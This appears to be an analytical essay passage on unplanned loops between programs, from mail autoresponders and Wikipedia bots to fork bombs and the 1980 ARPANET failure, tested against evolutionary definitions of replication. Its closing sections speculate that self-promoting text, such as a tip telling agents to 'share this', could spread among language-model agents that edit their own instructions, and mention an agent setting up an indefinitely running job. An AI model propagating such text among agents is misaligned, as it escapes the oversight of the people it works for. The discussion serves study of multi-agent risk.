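In what Perrow calls a complex system, parts interact in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to pause. If a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody foresaw and that develops faster than people can understand it. Perrow calls such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often.

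The ARPANET failure fits this description well. A few dropped bits, together with a numbering rule that worked for any two versions, disabled the network, and operators couldn't isolate the problem. The booksellers' loop was complex in Perrow's sense but loosely coupled, since about a day passed between rounds. Either firm could have stopped it at any time, but apparently neither was monitoring it.

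Perrow also warned that safety devices add new parts, which create new interactions. Lambda's loop detection is a small example. When it stops a function, it can send the unprocessed event to a separate queue for inspection. If a customer has set that queue to trigger the same function, the event starts another loop, which Lambda must also stop.

Research on high-reliability organisations gives more reason for hope. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others studied organisations, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that run hazardous, complex systems with few serious accidents. They attributed this record to constant training, overlapping checks, attention to small errors, and letting the people closest to a problem make decisions. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck can halt flight operations.

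The two views are hard to test against each other, because after an accident one side can blame the system's structure and the other the way people ran it. Scott Sagan compared them in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found so many near misses that the evidence mostly favoured Perrow.

The high-reliability view helps explain why some loops end quickly. RussBot's developer was watching the bot closely and soon stopped its loop with Cydebot, and Wikipedia's bot approval makes an owner responsible for each bot. But a carrier's crew belongs to one organisation and trains together, while the two booksellers were separate firms and nobody had the job of watching how their programs interacted. Perrow's argument seems stronger for loops of this kind.

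*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, raises a similar concern that an AI agent may work as intended on its own and still contribute to serious harm in a network. The report's main example of a feedback loop is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs didn't cause the crash, but the programs are widely thought to have contributed by exploiting temporary imbalances.

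According to the report, flash crashes differ from other feedback loops in their speed. Competition pushes firms to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them, so the report predicts more instability as such programs spread. It acknowledges that most research so far has used small, abstract games with simple learning programs. It suggests that regulators could require pauses, make systems return to earlier strategies when their behaviour crosses a threshold, or limit how many agents interact.

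A pause makes programs less tightly dependent on each other and gives people time to react. In 2010, a five-second halt in trading of the most important stock-index futures was enough for prices to stabilise, according to US regulators. An exchange can impose such a halt because all trading in a contract passes through it. But two agents that belong to different companies and correspond by email have no common operator who could pause them both.

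## How close these loops come to replication

Some loops get past every safeguard and run for years, and a few multiply until they fill a machine or a network. Living things also persist and multiply, and Perlman wrote that the ARPANET's faulty updates spread "like a virus". A virus is also a replicator, which means its copies inherit its variations, and some variants spread better than others. Most loops between programs lack at least one of these features.

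### What evolution requires

*The units of selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject.

1. The individuals in a population differ from each other.
2. Individuals that differ survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

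None of the principles mentions genes, so they can apply to messages or processes as well as animals.

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in 1976 and later defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Taken alone, that definition would cover every email sent to a mailing list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) lists three properties that Dawkins expected of replicators: they last, they produce many copies, and the copies are accurate. The philosopher David Hull also required a replicator to pass on its structure largely intact in successive replications. A copy must therefore be able to give rise to further copies, which a postage stamp, for example, cannot do.

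In *What's the matter with memes?*, Aunger gives four conditions for replication. The source must help cause the copy, the two must be similar, the similarity must come from the source, and the source and copy must coexist for a while. Aunger counts genes and computer viruses among the known replicators.

Evolution can also happen with less accurate copying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Godfrey-Smith treats replicators as a special case. Offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. A loop might therefore evolve without meeting Hull's definition.

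### Why a fire is not a replicator

Szathmáry, in *The evolution of replicators* (2000), repeats the biologist John Maynard Smith's example of fire. A fire spreads by lighting more fires, but its colour, shape and temperature depend on its surroundings, not on whether a match or a burner lit it. *Driving forces in the origins of life* excludes fires from its definition of life for the same reason. A candle flame takes in fuel, grows and lights other flames, but those flames inherit nothing from it.

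*A New Replicator* (Zachar and Szathmáry, 2010) quotes a test that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry proposed. A process in which one A gives rise to two As is replication only if the same process would produce two Bs when a B takes the place of the A.

An exchange of holiday notices fails this test. Each responder sends text that its owner stored in advance. If a faulty line garbled one notice, the other responder would still reply with its usual text, so the error would not be passed on.

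*On the definition of a self-sustaining chemical reaction system* is more generous and connects the molecules that trigger such a reaction with a preliminary kind of heredity. A reviewer, whose comments appear with the article, found the idea attractive but asked how it differed from the heredity of living things. Even on this view, a mail loop has very little heredity, because the first message determines whether there is a loop but does not affect what the later messages contain.

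Multiplying messages doesn't give a loop heredity. Zachar and Szathmáry distinguish processes that replace a thing with one equivalent from processes that produce two or more. Two autoresponders replying to each other only replace one message with another. Five autoresponders on a mailing list multiply their notices fourfold each round, but each notice still inherits nothing from the one that triggered it.

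Identical copies may not count as new individuals. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Philosophy of Biology*, describes biologists who regard asexual reproduction in plants as growth, because the offshoot has the same genes as the plant it came from. By that reasoning, a fork bomb would be one large individual with 32,768 parts. Whether the copying is called reproduction or growth, natural selection cannot act on differences between the copies, because there are none.

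### Limited and unlimited heredity

Replicators also differ in how many variants they can have. If something consists of k units in a row, and each unit can be one of n kinds, then there are

n^k

possible variants. A strand of DNA with 100 units of four kinds has 4^100, or about 10^60. Zachar and Szathmáry compare this number with the size of the population. Heredity is limited if there are more individuals than possible variants, and unlimited if there are at least as many possible variants as individuals.

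A population with limited heredity can soon contain every possible variant, after which only their proportions can change. With unlimited heredity, most possible variants have never existed, so a lineage can keep producing new ones.

Limited heredity still allows some evolution. Prions are misfolded proteins that cause normal proteins to misfold in the same way. Researchers first thought that a prion could pass on only one bit of information, normal or misfolded, but later found several strains. Zachar and Szathmáry describe experiments by Li and colleagues in which different strains spread depending on whether a prion inhibitor was present.

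### Six loops compared

| Loop | Item copied | What copies it | Do variants arise? | Do copies keep the variation? | Do variants spread differently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail loop | Usually none, since each notice comes from a stored text | Autoresponders | Rarely | Only if replies quote earlier messages | Barely |
| Alternating edits | One of two versions of a line | Two bots with conflicting rules | People introduce them | Not in the disputed line | No, there is only one page |
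| Retried requests | A request stored by the client | The client | Yes, users ask for different things | Yes, but a retry has no copies of its own | Yes, slow requests fail more often |
| Fork bomb | A process and its data | The operating system | Rarely | Yes | Possibly, but the table fills within seconds |
| ARPANET updates | An update and its number | Every node | Yes, through dropped bits | Yes | Yes, but in a circle |
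| Text between agents | Wording, ideas and instructions | Language models and file tools | Constantly | Partly | Plausibly, but nobody has measured it |

Mail loops have heredity when each reply includes the previous message. In the loop that Von Rospach found between Majordomo and a former employee's automatic reply, an altered word would have reappeared in every later message. Length was also inherited, and it slowed the copying because each round trip took longer as the messages grew, but no shorter message was competing with them.

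The mathematicians' page that Mathbot and FrescoBot kept editing also preserved some changes. If a person corrected a comma elsewhere on the page, both bots left the correction alone. But the page did not multiply, and each bot wrote the disputed line as its own rule required, so Mathbot's next update would have overwritten a third version of the link.

Retries are accurate copies, and they undergo a kind of selection. When a server is slightly slow, the requests that need the most work are the most likely to time out, so clients resend these more often than the rest. But the client makes each retry from its stored original, so an error introduced in one retry would not carry over to the next.

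The fork bomb has unlimited heredity by Zachar and Szathmáry's definition. A fork copies data as well as code, so a change in one process passes to all its later descendants. One kilobyte of data has 2^8192 possible states, far more than the 32,768 slots in the process table.

The student's faulty homework program, which forks in each of ten rounds, even passes on a trait that affects reproduction. Every copy inherits the count of rounds completed so far. A copy made in the first round has nine rounds left and will have 511 descendants, while a copy made in the tenth will have none. But the count rises at the same rate in every lineage until all of them stop, so selection couldn't build on this difference.

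An endless fork bomb fills the process table before a variant that copies itself slightly faster can become much more common. A variant that made 1 per cent more copies per round would have gained only 16 per cent on the others after 15 doublings. Once the table is full, no process ends unless somebody kills it, so no slots open up for the faster variant.

### The three ARPANET updates

The 1980 ARPANET failure is the unintended loop that comes closest to evolution. *Vulnerabilities of network control protocols* (Rosen, 1981) is the main primary source on the failure and was written at Bolt Beranek and Newman, whose engineers restored the network.

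The three updates, numbered 44, 40 and 8, were identical except for those numbers. Nodes stored the contents of updates in a table instead of keeping the packets they had sent, and if a neighbour failed to confirm receipt, they rebuilt the packet from the table. Rosen thought it likely that a faulty node had to resend update 44 at least twice and that its memory dropped one bit each time, so the rebuilt packet went out as 40 and later as 8.

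From then on, the other nodes copied 40 and 8 as accurately as they copied 44. This meets Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's test, because a B had taken the place of an A and the network produced more Bs. The updates also meet Aunger's four conditions. A received update caused each new one, the new one had the same contents, those contents came from the received update, and the node kept its own record while the copies travelled on. IMP 50, which had issued the original updates, was off the network during the outage, so every copy in circulation came from another copy.

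The number also affected how an update spread, because nodes forwarded only updates that counted as later. Each node's table held only the latest update from any given node, so the three versions competed for the same place. Dawkins similarly describes a gene's rivals as the alternative versions that could occupy its position on the chromosome, and other genes as part of its environment.

All three of Lewontin's principles therefore seem to hold, at least briefly. If only 44 and 40 had been present, 44 would have replaced 40 everywhere, which is selection in its simplest form. But 8 displaced 44 and 40 displaced 8, so none had a lasting advantage. Rosen's team found them queued in the nodes' memory in the repeating order 8, 40, 44. Each made up a third of the queue, and nothing in the rule would have changed those shares.

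The updates' six-bit sequence numbers allowed only 64 variants. Under the network's rule, each could be displaced by 31 or 32 of the others, so there was no best number for selection to favour. These updates filled most of the buffers in the nodes that Rosen's team examined, so the copies very probably outnumbered the possible variants, and the updates therefore had limited heredity.

The faulty memory could produce even fewer variants. Dropping bits from 44 can give only 40, 36, 32, 12, 8, 4 and 0, which has no bits left to drop. Rosen mentions that dropped bits sometimes come back, which would allow a return to a higher number, but only to one of these or to 44 itself.

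Besides its number, each update listed the node's neighbours and the average delay on each line. An error in that list would presumably have been copied too, so an update could take far more than 64 forms. But the nodes compared only the numbers when deciding which update to keep, so differences in the rest had no effect on spread. Zachar and Szathmáry treat two forms as equivalent if selection cannot sort them better than chance. By that definition, updates with the same number were equivalent, which leaves only 64 distinct forms.

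An update normally reached almost every node in about a tenth of a second. Even if the clogged network took ten times as long, more than 14,000 waves of copies could have crossed it in four hours. Those waves would still have left the network with the same three numbers in the same proportions.

A longer sequence number would not have produced lasting selection either. The 64-bit numbers that Perlman preferred allow about 18 billion billion variants, and a higher number always displaces a lower one. If an error raised a number, the higher number would spread to every node. This would be directional selection, but the copying would stop once every node had the higher number. On the ARPANET, the circular comparison kept the copying going but also prevented any version from taking over.

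### The objection that the nodes did the copying

One might object that the updates did not replicate, since they were only data that the nodes received, stored, rebuilt and sent on. A photocopied page doesn't reproduce itself either, since the photocopier makes the copy.

But genes and viruses also depend on machinery outside themselves. DNA needs a cell's enzymes to be copied, and a virus needs a cell that it did not build. Some critics thought Dawkins was claiming that a strand of DNA on a glass slide might start copying itself, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no biologist has ever believed this.

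Such cases fit Godfrey-Smith's category of scaffolded reproducers, which rely on machinery that is not their own. Genes and viruses are examples. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* summarises the classification, which also includes simple reproducers and collective reproducers. A bacterium is a simple reproducer because it has its own machinery. An animal is a collective reproducer because it is made of cells that can reproduce themselves. Self-copying computer programs depend on outside machinery in much the same way as scaffolded reproducers. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), they mainly copy a description, and the host system does the construction.

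The objection would therefore exclude viruses too, so it does not show that the ARPANET's updates were not replicators. But it does point to a real difference in what the copies contribute. A virus carries instructions that make a cell do things it would not otherwise do, and a mutation can change those instructions. The number in an ARPANET update determined only whether a node treated that update as later than another.

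Zachar and Szathmáry discuss a similar case, the bird's nest, which multiplies along with the birds that need it to breed. They conclude that a nest can count as a dependent replicator, and that the heritable information lies mostly in the bird. On the ARPANET, that information lay mostly in the nodes' program, which contained the rules for comparing, storing and forwarding updates. The program was the same on every node and did not change until the engineers replaced it. Holiday notices are less like replicators than nests are, because the responders that produce them don't multiply.

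### What people had built

In most of these loops, though not all, people deliberately built the machinery that copies or answers, and the only unplanned part was how long it kept running. Programmers designed autoresponders to answer email, bots to correct pages, clients to retry, and ARPANET nodes to flood the network with updates.

Two cases are partial exceptions. On the ARPANET, the variation was also unplanned, because the engineers had designed the nodes to copy updates but not to produce new versions of them. When Ash and Flux were told to answer each other, an agent built part of the loop. Flux used a scheduler that people had built to set up a job that would check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

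Self-copying programs can even arise without anybody writing them. For decades, researchers mostly wrote the copying code themselves. In Tierra, a simulated computer, Ray started with a hand-written program that copied itself, and its mutating descendants competed for processor time and memory. Some became parasites on others. In 2024, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with random programs in a very simple language and let them interact. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) reports that self-replicating programs emerged, although the researchers had set no explicit goal for them.

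*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) adds tasks to such an experiment. The system fills grids with random programs, mutates them, and lets those that solve a mathematical problem interact more often, but it never copies a program itself. Over a million rounds, self-copying programs consistently emerged and spread across the grids. They overwrote programs that could not copy themselves, even ones that solved their tasks. Successful lineages usually ended up both copying themselves and solving tasks.

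These results refute any general claim that programs can replicate only if people give them the means, but they don't show that replication could easily arise in a mail system. In the experiments, programs can rewrite each other, mutations keep occurring, and nobody interrupts the run. An email can trigger a holiday responder, but it can't change the responder's code.

### What a loop would need

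To evolve, a loop would need copies that inherit variations, some of which make the copies spread better. That advantage must hold against more than one rival, unlike the advantage of the number 44. Better variants must also be able to replace others, which a full process table prevents.

Text that language-model agents pass to each other comes closest to meeting these requirements in principle. It can vary almost without limit. It can also change the agent that receives it, since agents such as Ash and Flux can edit their own instructions. An agent might read a useful tip, save it in its instructions and later recommend it to others. A version of the tip that ends with "share this with the agents you work with" would probably reach more of them than one that doesn't.

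It is less clear whether such text would inherit enough. Szathmáry argues that people don't pass on ideas by copying them. When a teacher explains Newton's second law, the students form their own version and test it until their answers match the teacher's closely enough. Aunger adds that a message rarely contains everything needed to recover its meaning, and that messages in experiments decay quickly as people pass them on. An agent that rewords a tip is in a similar position, but it can also copy a file exactly, which students can't do with a teacher's knowledge.

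The required accuracy depends on the size of the advantage. The biologist George Williams held that heritable information matters for evolution only if selection for or against it is several times stronger than its rate of change. Suppose a phrase makes a text spread 1 per cent better, but rewording removes the phrase from one copy in ten. The version with the phrase then grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.9 ≈ 0.91 per generation relative to the rest, so it dwindles. If agents kept the phrase in 999 copies out of 1,000, the factor would be about 1.009, and the version would slowly take over.

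Aunger cites work by Henrich and Boyd showing that a tradition can last and improve even when many people learn it from each other inaccurately, provided they share a tendency to favour certain versions. Agents that run on the same language model might well share such tendencies, but much of what stayed constant would then come from the model and not from the text they pass on.

The remaining requirement is time. If one copy in a thousand carries a variant that spreads 1 per cent better, the variant needs about 700 generations to make up half the population. This would take 23 minutes at one generation every two seconds, the pace at which Young's autoresponder created support tickets, and 58 years at one generation a month, the typical pace of reverts between Wikipedia bots. Even a slightly complex adaptation would need many such changes, one after another.

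Loops that run fast enough for this tend to attract attention. The ARPANET's updates made the network unusable, so engineers began working on the problem almost immediately. Mathbot and FrescoBot went unnoticed for two and a half years, but they made at most 41 reverts on any one page. Ash and Flux stopped after about an hour, and because they were two agents working on one project, there was no population of competing texts.

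The Majordomo loop combined speed and obscurity better than the other loops. It ran unnoticed for months, but only one message ever circulated, so no variant could displace another.
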